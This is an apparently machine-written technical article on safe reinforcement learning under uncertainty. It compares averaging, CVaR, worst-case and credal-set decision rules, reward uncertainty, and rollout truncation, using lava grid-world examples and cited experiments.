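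The large number of models also weakens the guarantee. Each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the proposition guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. With larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the harm more often than the proposition required, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a high α usually led to an underestimate.

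Acting on the worst plausible prediction can even be less cautious than acting on the average, because the guardrail excludes improbable models individually, regardless of their combined probability. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.85 to the dry floor and 0.01 to each of fifteen different defects, any of which would certainly drop it into the lava. The averaged harm probability is 17.5%, so an agent that uses the average declines the path. With α at 0.05, each defect is too improbable to enter the plausible set, so an agent that uses the worst plausible prediction considers only the dry floor and accepts the path.

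Bengio and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. They list as an open problem how to limit the resulting loss of usefulness. They also say that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the weights alone. The agent in the fifteen-cell grid can quickly check both models, but with a neural network it would have to search a vast number of possible models before every action to find the most alarming one that still fits the data.

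### Between the average and the worst case

A designer who finds averaging too bold and the worst case too timid can choose something in between. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share of outcomes. If τ is that share and L is the loss, then

CVaR_τ(L) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ VaR_u(L) du,

where VaR_u(L), the value-at-risk, is the smallest loss that the outcome has at most a probability u of exceeding. For a sample of a hundred losses and τ = 0.1, CVaR is simply the average of the ten largest. At τ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

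The agent can apply this to its uncertainty about the floor by treating the short route's probability of harm as the loss. The worst 10% of cases all have a slippery floor. The worst 20% are half slippery and half dry, so their average probability of harm is 25.9%.

| Worst share averaged (τ) | Harm probability used | Decision at a 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 7.6% | Accept |
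| 50% | 12.1% | Decline |
| 20% | 25.9% | Decline |
| 10% or less | 48.8% | Decline |

On this floor, the agent declines once τ falls to about 65%, which means it ignores the best 35% of the possibilities.

An agent can also apply CVaR to the outcomes of its attempts on a floor it knows. On a floor known to be dry, 3.0% of attempts on the short route end in lava. These are all among the worst tenth of attempts, so 30% of that tenth end in lava. Using CVaR this way makes the agent more averse to chance (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas applying it to the candidate floors makes the agent more averse to its own ignorance (epistemic uncertainty).

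*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the average, CVaR and the worst case as different ways to summarise the agent's expected returns under all the candidate models. The choice of summary affects how hard it is to plan.

Planners usually use dynamic programming, which computes the value of each cell from the values of the cells the agent can reach next. This method gives the wrong answer when the planner averages over possible floors. It uses the average slip rate of 2.9% for every move and gets a risk of 8.5% for the short route, the same as on a floor known to have that rate. The correct average is 7.6%. All three risky moves take place on the same floor, so a clean first move makes it more likely that the next two will be clean, but the cell-by-cell calculation treats each move as if it were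 on a new floor. Worst-case planning doesn't have this problem here, because the slippery floor is the worst one for every cell and both methods give 48.8%.

Benyamine and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the environment is fixed but unknown, the worst case and the best case are the only summaries for which state-by-state planning is always valid. The theorem covers summaries that depend only on the probabilities of the different returns and never fall when every return rises. If the environment changes at random before each step, the average works too, but CVaR still doesn't. This convenience helps to explain why so many planners use the worst case, in what researchers call robust Markov decision processes, but it doesn't show which rule is safer. In a small grid, an agent can avoid the problem by evaluating each whole route under each floor.

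### A car that has never seen a crash

CVaR can't protect an agent from a hazard that its model leaves out. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a paper from October 2026, combine it with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that are plausible given the data. In their driving experiment, the set for each cell is a range of crash probabilities. A probability stays in the range if it makes the recorded data at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After k visits without a crash, the top of the range is

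1 − 0.15^(1/k).

This is the count-based bound from the previous section with 0.15 in place of 0.05. It gives 85% after one visit, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The method needs no prior, but it needs more data. On the fifteen-cell grid, the agent would need 55 clean moves before the short route came within the tolerance. An agent that knows the slip rate is either 0.01 or 0.2 and uses an α of 0.05 would need four.

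The driving grid has 64 open cells. A short route to the goal takes eight steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. Each step subtracts 1 point, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The car has to plan from a fixed set of records, which contains a thousand visits to every ordinary cell but only between one and fifty visits to each hazard cell.

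Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first maximised its expected reward, using the observed crash frequency in each cell as the crash probability. The second used the same frequencies but minimised CVaR, with τ = 0.1. The third also minimised CVaR, but assumed the worst crash probabilities in the credal sets. They generated 150 sets of records for each number of visits, and each agent drove its chosen route a thousand times per set.

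The agent that maximised expected reward crashed in about 27% of drives. The one that applied CVaR to observed frequencies drove into the hazard as long as the records contained no crash, because it estimated the crash probability as zero and so even the worst tenth of its simulated drives went well. The agent with credal sets never crashed. It avoided the hazard cells both when it had too few records to rule out danger and when it had enough to confirm it.

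The result was similar on a map with 8,126 open cells, where the shortcut crossed twelve hazard cells and had a 13.5% chance of a crash. The agent that applied CVaR to observed frequencies always took the shortcut when it had 67 or fewer records per hazard cell, and reliably avoided it only when it had at least 167. The agent with credal sets took the detour every time.

These experiments show that plausible sets can prevent missed hazards, but they can't measure how many needless refusals the sets cause. The shortcut was unsafe by the 10% standard on both maps, so a car that always took the detour would have done just as well. A fairer test would include maps where the shortcut is harmless.

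The shortcut also had the higher expected reward, 20.4 points against 14 for the detour. It was the right choice for an agent that had the correct crash probabilities and maximized only its average score. The agents on the small map therefore differed partly in their estimates of the crash probabilities and partly in how much weight they gave to avoiding a crash.

Löhr and colleagues also simulated a hospital deciding whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Records of some kinds of sepsis were scarce. Compared with a model that minimised expected cost, their method reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average cost from 1.63 to 1.97. The same decision rule with credal sets from a different method also reduced the worst costs, but it roughly tripled the average cost because it sent nearly every patient to intensive care. How much a cautious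 rule raises the average cost therefore depends on how well the credal set fits the evidence.

### The case for each rule

Averaging is the right rule for an agent that wants the lowest expected loss and has a sound prior, and it can still lead to caution. On the uncertain floor, the short route saves about two moves but carries a 7.6% risk of lava, so it is worth taking only if falling into the lava is less bad than making about 26 extra moves (2 ÷ 0.076). If the fall is worse than that, the agent takes the long route without considering the worst case at all. Averaging also weights each danger by its probability, so a remote possibility can't outweigh everything else.

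The average prediction can mislead the agent if its prior is wrong. Suppose 30% of floors are slippery, but the agent believes only 10% are. The short route then leads to the lava 16.7% of the time, but the agent calculates 7.6% and takes it. An agent that acts on the worst plausible floor declines the route whether 10% or 30% of floors are slippery. But a wrong prior can mislead this agent too, because the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues also depends on the prior. If the designer had given the slippery floor a prior weight of 0.04, it would never have entered the plausible set with α at 0.05, and the agent would have taken the short route without making a test move.

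More data reduces the disagreement. After ten clean moves, the agent that started with a weight of 10% on the slippery floor calculates an average harm probability of 3.6%, compared with 5.2% for one that started with the correct 30%. Both are within the tolerance, so the mistake in the prior no longer changes the decision. The choice between the rules matters most when the agent has little evidence and can't safely collect more.

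That is also when a worst-case rule can forbid everything. Suppose the agent gives 6% weight to the possibility that the whole floor is weak, so that either route has a 50% chance of dropping it into the lava. With α at 0.05, this model is in the plausible set, so a worst-case agent declines the short route, the long route and any test moves that could have shown that the floor was sound. An averaging agent estimates a 3% chance of harm on the long route and takes it. On the driving grid, the detour was acceptable only because the car had so many records of it. With twenty crash-free visits to each cell instead of a thousand, the worst-case chance of a crash along the detour would have been 91%.

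In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (2020) considers an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of models. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can defer to a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen proves that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The theory requires a mentor and applies to an idealised agent with unlimited computing power.

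*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the average prediction, with a margin for error. Its guardrail, designed for an AI system that predicts the answers to questions, uses the system's overall probability of harm without searching for the worst plausible model. The designer sets the threshold low to allow for mistakes in the estimate. A similar margin would work on the uncertain floor. If the designer lowered the threshold for the averaged harm probability from 10% to 5%, the agent would decline at first and accept after five clean moves, one more than it needs with the plausible set at α = 0.05.

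This guardrail also compares the expected harm of answering with that of withholding an answer. A danger that is equally great in both cases doesn't count against answering, so it can't block everything as the weak floor did. But the paper's safety argument excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, which is the risk on an uncertain floor. The argument also assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. According to the paper, the threshold needs a separate analysis wherever doing nothing carries its own risk.

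## What if the agent has never met the hazard before?

On the uncertain floor, the agent knows that lava is harmful but not how often it will slip into it. An agent can also have the opposite problem: it correctly predicts which cell it will enter but doesn't know that the cell is harmful. Suppose the floor of the fifteen-cell grid is so dry that the agent never slips, and the designer trained it only on grids without lava. It now sees three red cells between itself and the goal. It can predict exactly where each move leads, but it hasn't learned what reward to expect from entering a red cell.

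The agent can measure a slip rate without risk by making test moves on the top row, but it can learn the value of a red cell from its own experience only by entering one. It therefore needs other evidence about red cells, or a rule for acting without that evidence.

### A reward written for a world without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) looks for that evidence in the reward function. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on dirt and grass, but she doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally gives lava whatever value the formula happens to produce, and may drive through it.

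The alternative is for the robot to treat the written reward as a clue to what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that she would really approve of in the training environment. Let w list the true value of each kind of terrain, and let φ list how much of each kind the robot crosses in training when it follows the written reward. Then

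P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ),

where β is larger the more competent the robot assumes Alice to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w.

There was no lava in training, so the lava entry in φ is zero whichever reward Alice wrote, and the true value of lava drops out of the formula. Alice would have been just as likely to write this reward if she hated lava as if she loved it. As long as the robot's prior treats each terrain separately, reading the reward sharpens its estimates for dirt and grass but doesn't change its belief about lava. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), notes that the true rewards the robot considers need not come from the set the designer chose from. The robot can therefore consider a penalty for lava even if Alice had no way to write one down.

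For this inference, the robot must know which environments Alice had in mind and have a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features. They expect the method to fail if, for example, the features are the colour values of each cell, because no weighted sum of those is likely to match what Alice wants.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't keep the agent out

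Suppose the fifteen-cell grid again gives 50 points for the goal and −1 for each move. The agent treats the red cells as walkable and assigns equal probability to a reward of −10, 0 or +10 points for entering one. Walking straight along the bottom row takes four moves and crosses three red cells, while going round by the middle row takes six moves.

| Value of a red cell | Straight across | Round by the middle row |
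|---|---|---|
| −10 | 16 | 44 |
| 0 | 46 | 44 |
| +10 | 76 | 44 |
| Average | 46 | 44 |

An agent that maximises its average score walks into the lava to save two moves, even though it has correctly worked out that it doesn't know what red cells are worth. A route's score is a sum of terrain values, so averaging over the possible values gives the same answer as planning with the average value, which is zero. Rohin Shah made the same point for the Alignment Newsletter, commenting on the pessimistic agent that Cohen designed to defer to a mentor. Inverse Reward Design makes the agent uncertain about a new lava tile, but the tile's expected reward is still zero, so the agent needs a risk-averse planner to avoid it.

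A planner that compares worst cases gives the straight route 16 points and takes the detour. It would do so if its worst-case value for a red cell were anything below −2/3 of a point, because the detour loses only two points and the straight route crosses three red cells.

When rewards are uncertain, a worst-case planner picks the route whose lowest score across the candidate rewards is highest. Adding the same number to every route's score under one candidate can change the planner's choice, even though it doesn't change which route is better under that candidate. Suppose candidate X scores routes A and B at 10 and 8, and candidate Y scores them at 10 and 20. The worst score is 10 for A and 8 for B, so the planner picks A. If we subtract 15 from both of Y's scores, the worst score becomes −5 for A and 5 for B, so the planner picks B.

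The planner therefore needs a reference point that has the same value under every candidate. If this is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the robot's average behaviour in training, which encourages it to look for a route like the ones it already knows. They suspected this worked because their test maps usually contained such a route.

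Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid-world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. When the robot's sensors gave it a separate label for each terrain, combining inference with worst-case planning reliably kept it out of the lava. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 noisy numbers for each cell, with no label for lava. It did about as well as before if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. But if a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. A robot that took the reward literally did badly because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target. The robot that inferred the true reward struggled because the classifier's labels are not a weighted sum of the original numbers. It had to find a weighted sum that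 matched the behaviour in training and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

### Training a policy against the worst reward models

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, don't need a model of the designer. They train an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations, and the agent then improves its policy over many rounds. In each round, it:

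1. draws N networks from the ensemble;
2. calculates how well its current policy would do under each network's rewards;
3. averages the rewards predicted by the k networks under which the policy does worst;
4. shifts the policy towards actions that would have done better under that average.

This is the k-of-N method. If k equals N, the agent plans for the average. If k is 1 and N is large, it plans for something close to the worst case, and intermediate values of k approximate conditional value-at-risk. In the red-cell example, suppose the agent draws three networks, which value a red cell at −10, 0 and +10. The straight route scores 46 with k = 3, 31 with k = 2 and 16 with k = 1, so the agent goes around the red cells unless k is 3. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the best policy found approaches the best possible one by this measure, with an error bound that halves when the number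 of rounds quadruples. The proof takes the ensemble as given, so it doesn't protect the agent if all the networks are wrong in the same way.

Their simplest experiment uses images of handwritten digits. The agent gets 1 point for choosing the action that matches the digit and nothing for choosing the wrong digit. An eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. The researchers trained 2,000 networks, 20 new ones for each of 100 rounds. The table shows how often the agent asked for help.

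| Images | One ordinary network | 1-of-20, all images together | 1-of-20, each image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | Almost never | Almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | Under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |

The last two columns use the same networks and the same k and N. When the agent prepares for all the images together, it looks for the network that is worst on average across thousands of pictures, and that network may be quite optimistic about any particular boot. When the agent considers each image separately, it can find the worst network for that boot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a similar effect in Lavaland, where taking the worst value separately at each step worked much better than taking the worst reward function for a whole route. Their planner had only a limited sample of reward functions, few of which gave low rewards to every terrain at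 once.

The agent learned from training that the eleventh action, asking for help, was safe. The reward for that action never varied, so every network learned to predict 0.25 for it whatever the image, while the networks' predictions for the other ten actions diverged on unfamiliar images. The agent needs enough data to learn this. With noise added to the rewards and only 1% of the digits used for training, making the agent more pessimistic didn't make it more cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a small but steady reward. With 10% of the digits, more pessimism made the agent more cautious again.

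### A car that has seen obstacles only in the ditch

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested the method on a driving grid-world with a two-lane road and a ditch on either side. The car sees two cells ahead and drives at up to three cells per step. It earns 1 point for each cell it moves forward and loses 2 for each ditch cell. If it drives over an obstacle, it loses twice its speed in points, or 6 points at full speed. When it changes lanes, it moves forward one cell less.

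In the familiar version, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in the new version they can appear on the road. The researchers trained another 2,000 networks on the familiar rewards, set N to 20 and varied k from 1 to 20. The more pessimistic policies drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often, and hit them at lower speeds. The policies without pessimism almost always drove at full speed, because driving fast on the road had always earned more in training.

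The car had some relevant experience, since the training data included collisions in the ditch. Some networks extended the penalty for those collisions to obstacles on the road and others didn't, and the pessimistic policies planned for the networks that did. If none had, even the most pessimistic of the twenty networks would have treated the road as clear. The experiment therefore shows that a car can be cautious about a known hazard in a new place, which is easier than recognising a hazard unlike anything it has met.

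It also can't show how often the caution was needless, because the researchers deliberately left the rewards in the new version undefined and judged the driving by whether it looked sensible. If the obstacles on the road had been paper bags, the same slow driving would have wasted time.

The method covers uncertainty about rewards only. It assumes that the agent knows exactly where its actions lead, so it would not help a car that might skid. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that when the agent is unsure where its actions lead, a sound algorithm appears to need policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, and there are far too many of those to search. History matters on the uncertain floor, for example, because each move without a slip changes the estimated risk of the next one.

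### Plants that nobody has graded

A robot may have to keep working where nobody scores its actions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that watered plants in a 10-by-10 room and saw its rewards only in the left half. It earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for watering a wet one. The robot learned to predict the rewards and watered the plants properly in both halves. Then the researchers added cacti to the right half. The robot lost a point each time it watered a cactus, but it never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although the cacti looked different in its input.

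The researchers tested the k-of-N method, with 500 reward models, in a different garden where the left half also contained cacti, so the robot could learn that watering some plants is a mistake. The right half contained five new kinds of plant. The ordinary robot watered one of these about four times per episode, roughly as often as it watered normal plants, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8). Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this plant looked like a "super-plant" because its code was the exact opposite of a cactus's. With k = 1 and N = 10, the robot watered it about a fifth as often and watered normal plants slightly more. The ordinary robot hardly ever watered the other four kinds, so caution could make little difference.

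As with the car, the cautious robot had already met something similar that was bad. The new plants had no correct treatment either, so the experiment can't show which refusals were prudent and which were needless.

### When the new tile is harmless, or the only way through

If the red cells in the fifteen-cell grid were carpet instead of lava, the agent would have the same training, map and uncertainty. Any rule that keeps it off unfamiliar lava will therefore also keep it off unfamiliar carpet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason.

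On the original map, avoiding the carpet lowers the agent's score by two points. But suppose the red cells fill the middle column from top to bottom and the rest of the grid is ordinary floor. Every route to the goal now crosses a red cell, and the best one is worth 46 points plus the value of that cell. The agent's only alternative is to stay put, for 0 points. It crosses if the worst value it considers for a red cell is −10, but stays put and never reaches the goal if that value is −100. The choice changes at −46, and the training data contain no evidence about whether the true value is above or below that threshold, so the agent's choice depends on the designer's prior.

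All these methods treat novelty as a sign of danger. The obvious objection is that most new things are harmless and some hazards look familiar. In the image task, the cautious agent failed to ask for help mostly on letters that resemble digits, such as o, s and l. Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor looked the same as the ordinary one, and their ensemble's disagreement decreased on it.

An agent can learn from experience how new things tend to turn out. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained an ensemble in a grid-world where green marbles earn a point and red ones lose a point. They then added blue marbles, which the ensemble had never met, and trained a second policy that saw the ensemble's value estimates but not the marbles. This policy could learn how to act when the estimates looked unusual, but not what blue marbles look like. It was then tested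 with grey marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the policy. The agent picked up fewer grey marbles if the blue ones had lost it points in training than if they had earned it points. The cautious agent also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because it had to steer around the grey ones as well as the red.

This makes caution depend on a track record, which is better than assuming that everything new is bad. But building the record is slow and may be dangerous. Under the count-based bound used earlier for slips, an agent would have to try 29 new kinds of cell and find them all harmless before it could put the chance that the next kind is harmful below 10% (1 − 0.05^(1/29) = 9.8%). The bound also assumes that the next kind is drawn at random from the same mix as the others.

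Economists disagree about whether it is rational to avoid an option just because its probabilities are unknown. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe critics who think a rational agent should simply assign probabilities and act on them. Defenders answer that it isn't sensible to act confidently on a made-up prior. For example, someone asked whether Cydophines are also Abordites could say "50%", but "I don't know" seems a better answer.

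The agent also doesn't have to settle whether the new thing is dangerous if it has a familiar option of known value. In the red-cell example, the agent loses two points by going round, so refusing to cross is worthwhile if there is even a modest chance that the cells are lava. In the image task, the agent similarly gives up at most 0.75 points by asking for help.

Caution reduces performance more when the stakes are uneven. In another version of the image task, a correct answer earns between 1 and 10 points depending on the digit, mistakes on the higher digits lose more points, and asking for help earns only 0.05. When the most cautious policy treated each image as a crucial case, it asked for help on 10% of the familiar digits and chose correctly on only 84%, compared with 99% for the policy that planned for the average. When help was unavailable for some images and asking for it anyway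 brought the largest penalty, the cautious agent never asked. On images of clothing, it shifted towards the actions with the least to lose. An agent facing a full column of red cells has no similar lower-risk action, unless it can ask someone what the cells are.

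## How can a whole path be judged when model errors add up?

A simple safety check predicts the result of the agent's next move and blocks it if it is too likely to end in lava. This stops an agent in the middle row from stepping down. But small risks add up along a path, as they did with the exploding bandit. On a floor with a slip rate of 5%, every rightward move on the short route is within the 10% tolerance, yet the whole route has a 14.3% chance of harm (1 − 0.95³). The check can also come too late, because the agent may make its fatal mistake several moves before it reaches the lava.

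### Cells with no way back

Suppose the fifteen-cell grid is dry and the agent never slips, except in one cell in the middle row, marked I, where ice slopes towards the lava. An agent on the ice slides into the lava on its next move, whatever action it chooses.

```
top row       .   .   .   .   .
middle row    .   .   I   .   .
bottom row    S   L   L   L   G
```

When the agent stands just left of the ice, a one-move check allows it to move right because the predicted next cell is ice, not lava. Once the agent is on the ice, the check rejects every action, but the agent slides anyway. A check that looked two moves ahead would have found the danger in time for the agent to climb to the top row.

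Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable. Every sequence of actions from it leads to harm, even though the state itself isn't harmful. Their example is a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. To avoid this, the driver needs to look ahead only as far as the time it takes to stop. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), a simulated two-legged robot fails if its body rises above a height limit. The robot can't undo too strong a jump in mid-air, so it has to control its momentum before it leaves the ground.

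When outcomes are random, harm is rarely certain, so the definition needs a probability. A state is then irrecoverable if even the best policy from it leads to harm with a probability above the tolerance. The ice would still be irrecoverable at a tolerance of 10% if it dropped the agent into the lava only half the time. The original grid has no irrecoverable cells outside the lava, even with the slippery floor, because upward moves never slip, so the agent can always leave the middle row.

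### How errors accumulate in a simulated path

To look several moves ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into its model as the starting point for the next prediction. If each prediction has a probability ε of being wrong, independently of the others, then

probability that all H predictions are right = (1 − ε)^H.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a ten-step prediction is right 90% of the time and a hundred-step prediction only 37% of the time. If any wrong prediction might miss lava, an agent that tolerates a 10% chance of error could accept paths of at most ten steps. To accept a hundred-step path, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

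Errors in a model's predictions are often not independent, because they can share a cause. Suppose a robot's model is wrong by one centimetre at each step. If the errors point forwards or backwards at random, they partly cancel, and after a hundred steps the robot is typically about 10 centimetres from its predicted position. If the model always overestimates the robot's speed, the errors all point the same way and add up to a metre.

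An early error can also make later ones worse. After a few steps, the model is predicting from states it produced itself, which may be unlike anything in its training data. In an unstable system, such as a robot balancing on one leg, even a correct model would magnify an error in the starting state. If an error of one centimetre grows by 10% per step, it exceeds a metre after 50 steps.

Model exploitation is another reason not to treat the errors as independent. The agent favours paths that its model overrates, so a model that is wrong about 1% of randomly chosen moves may be wrong about a much higher percentage of the moves the agent selects.

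*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how much a model can overstate the total reward of a policy. It uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. If ε is now the largest gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones anywhere the agent uses the model, the bound over T steps is proportional to

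ε × Σ γ^t (t + 1), summed from t = 0 to T.

The factor t + 1 appears because an error at any step up to t can distort the estimated reward at step t. With almost no discounting, the sum is about 66 for T = 10 and about 5,150 for T = 100, so a path ten times as long allows an overestimate nearly eighty times as large. The designer can keep the bound small by shortening the simulated path or by using the model only where ε is small.

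### A penalty for the near future

Thomas and colleagues keep the simulated path short by assuming that harm follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. The designer specifies which states are harmful but doesn't have to know which ones are irrecoverable. When planning, the agent assumes that it would stay in a harmful state forever and lose C points at every step. C must be large enough for the agent to prefer any safe action to any unsafe one.

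Let ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C at every step after that. Its discounted total is then

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

At worst, a safe action earns r_min at every step for ever, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that the safe action is better if

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min,

which rearranges to

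C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.4 for H = 3 and 2.9 for H = 10. Because the agent loses C at every step, these values are equivalent to one-off penalties of about 14 and 29. For H = 100, C would have to exceed 37,000, because discounting gives such distant harm almost no weight.

This derivation uses the true consequences of each action, which the agent doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues assume that the learned model predicts a set of possible next states for every state and action, and that this set always contains the true next state. The agent plans for the worst state in each set, so it never overestimates an action's value. It then takes the action with the highest worst-case value. In the example, every unsafe action has a true value below −10, so if the chosen action's worst-case value is at least −10, that action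 must be safe.

The theorem gives no guarantee if no action reaches that value. This is likely to happen far from the training data, where the sets must be large to be sure to contain the true next state. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the agent that made five moves without slipping and concluded that it never slips. That agent's sets leave out the cell below the one it aims for, so the assumption that they contain the true next state fails where the lava is.

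The proof covers only deterministic environments. An appendix sketches an extension to environments with chance, but for rewards between −1 and 0, no penalty can satisfy its conditions. For example, one action might have a 9% chance of immediate harm and another an 11% chance of harm ten steps later. Only the first is within a 10% tolerance. But with γ = 0.9, harm ten steps away has only 35% of the weight of immediate harm, so the agent treats the second action's risk like a 3.8% chance of immediate harm. It therefore prefers the second action, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference.

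Thomas and colleagues trained four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. An episode ended when the robot fell or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. The agents used an ensemble to simulate ten steps from states they had already visited, and they calculated C from the rewards seen so far. Over five runs per method, these agents earned similar or higher rewards than agents trained with several safety methods that used no model of the environment, and had a fraction of the safety violations. A larger C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

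The theorem didn't apply to these agents, because they averaged over the ensemble's predictions instead of planning for the worst one. Thomas and colleagues had found that planning for the worst case was probably too conservative and kept the agents from exploring. The results are therefore evidence that a penalty and a short simulation can reduce accidents, but not that the proof's conditions hold in practice.

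### Stopping when uncertainty rises

A fixed horizon of ten steps may be too long where the model is poor and needlessly short where it is good. In *rollout truncation*, the agent stops simulating when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. An early version, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), adjusts the threshold to the model's typical uncertainty after one step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* removes the fixed limit on length and bases the threshold on the range of uncertainty in the recorded data.

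A threshold for single steps can miss many small errors that add up. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Infoprop, a method that adds a second threshold for the total uncertainty along the path. Agents commonly simulate each step with a randomly chosen member of the ensemble, which treats the members' disagreement as chance in the environment and makes the simulated paths spread out too widely. Infoprop instead combines the members' predictions to estimate the real randomness and records their disagreement separately.

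On the simulated hopper, Infoprop produced usable paths of up to 100 steps, compared with 10 or 11 for two earlier methods. On several tasks, agents trained on these longer paths did at least as well as agents trained with the better of the two earlier methods, but learning became unstable on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to how the agents learned from the simulated data.

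Stopping also matters when the agent plans with the model. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty as the largest difference between any two ensemble members. In its test on a simulated robot arm, a planner without the stopping rule did worse than the baseline policy.

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (September 2026), Zymla, Thiele and Pitz applied the idea to training the model itself. Their model has five prediction heads that receive the same input from a shared network, and it was trained on about six million recorded steps of a simulated four-legged robot. After a warm-up, the model forecast up to 32 steps ahead, predicting each step from the one before. The training program ended a forecast when the heads' average disagreement reached the level typical of a two-step forecast at the end of the warm-up, but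 never before the fourth step. As disagreement fell, the forecasts grew longer.

| Length of training forecasts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Forecast steps needed to match the first row's 32-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps, after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive rule needed 72% fewer forecast steps than the fixed length of 32 and gave the lowest error over 160 steps. Short forecasts were the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160. For comparison, always predicting the average state would give an error of about 1.

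This is limited evidence for safety, because the experiment didn't test whether a robot had fewer accidents. Zymla and colleagues also repeated the training with the same sequence of forecast lengths but without using the disagreement, and the model was just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short forecasts and lengthening them. Disagreement was useful because it found a good schedule automatically, but the threshold doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is accurate. The heads share much of their network, as in the robot model that Singh examined, so they can all make the same mistake.

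Truncation also leaves part of the path unjudged. If the simulation stops after eight steps without reaching lava, the agent knows only that its model predicts no lava in those eight steps. When simulated paths serve as training data, stopping early just means less data. But an agent deciding whether to take the path has to treat the unsimulated part as either safe or dangerous.

### Staying where the model is certain

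In an April 2026 paper, Eisele and colleagues describe Dyna-SAuR, a method that counts leaving the region where the model is certain as a failure, just like a fall. On the fifteen-cell grid, an agent that had tested only the top row would therefore decline the middle row, even if it had never seen lava there.

The method trains two policies. The control policy pursues the task, and the filter policy, a type of shield, corrects its actions. In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into a permitted and a forbidden part. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Training repeats the following steps:

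1. An ensemble learns to predict the environment from the data collected so far.
2. The filter learns in simulation alone. It earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and within the certain region, and loses 100 points if the simulated robot leaves that region or fails. A small deduction discourages it from forbidding more than it has to.
3. The control policy learns with the filter switched on and collects new data from the environment.

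The new data usually enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can permit more actions. Because the filter learns from long simulated paths, it can forbid an action, such as a jump the robot couldn't recover from, many steps before the failure that would follow.

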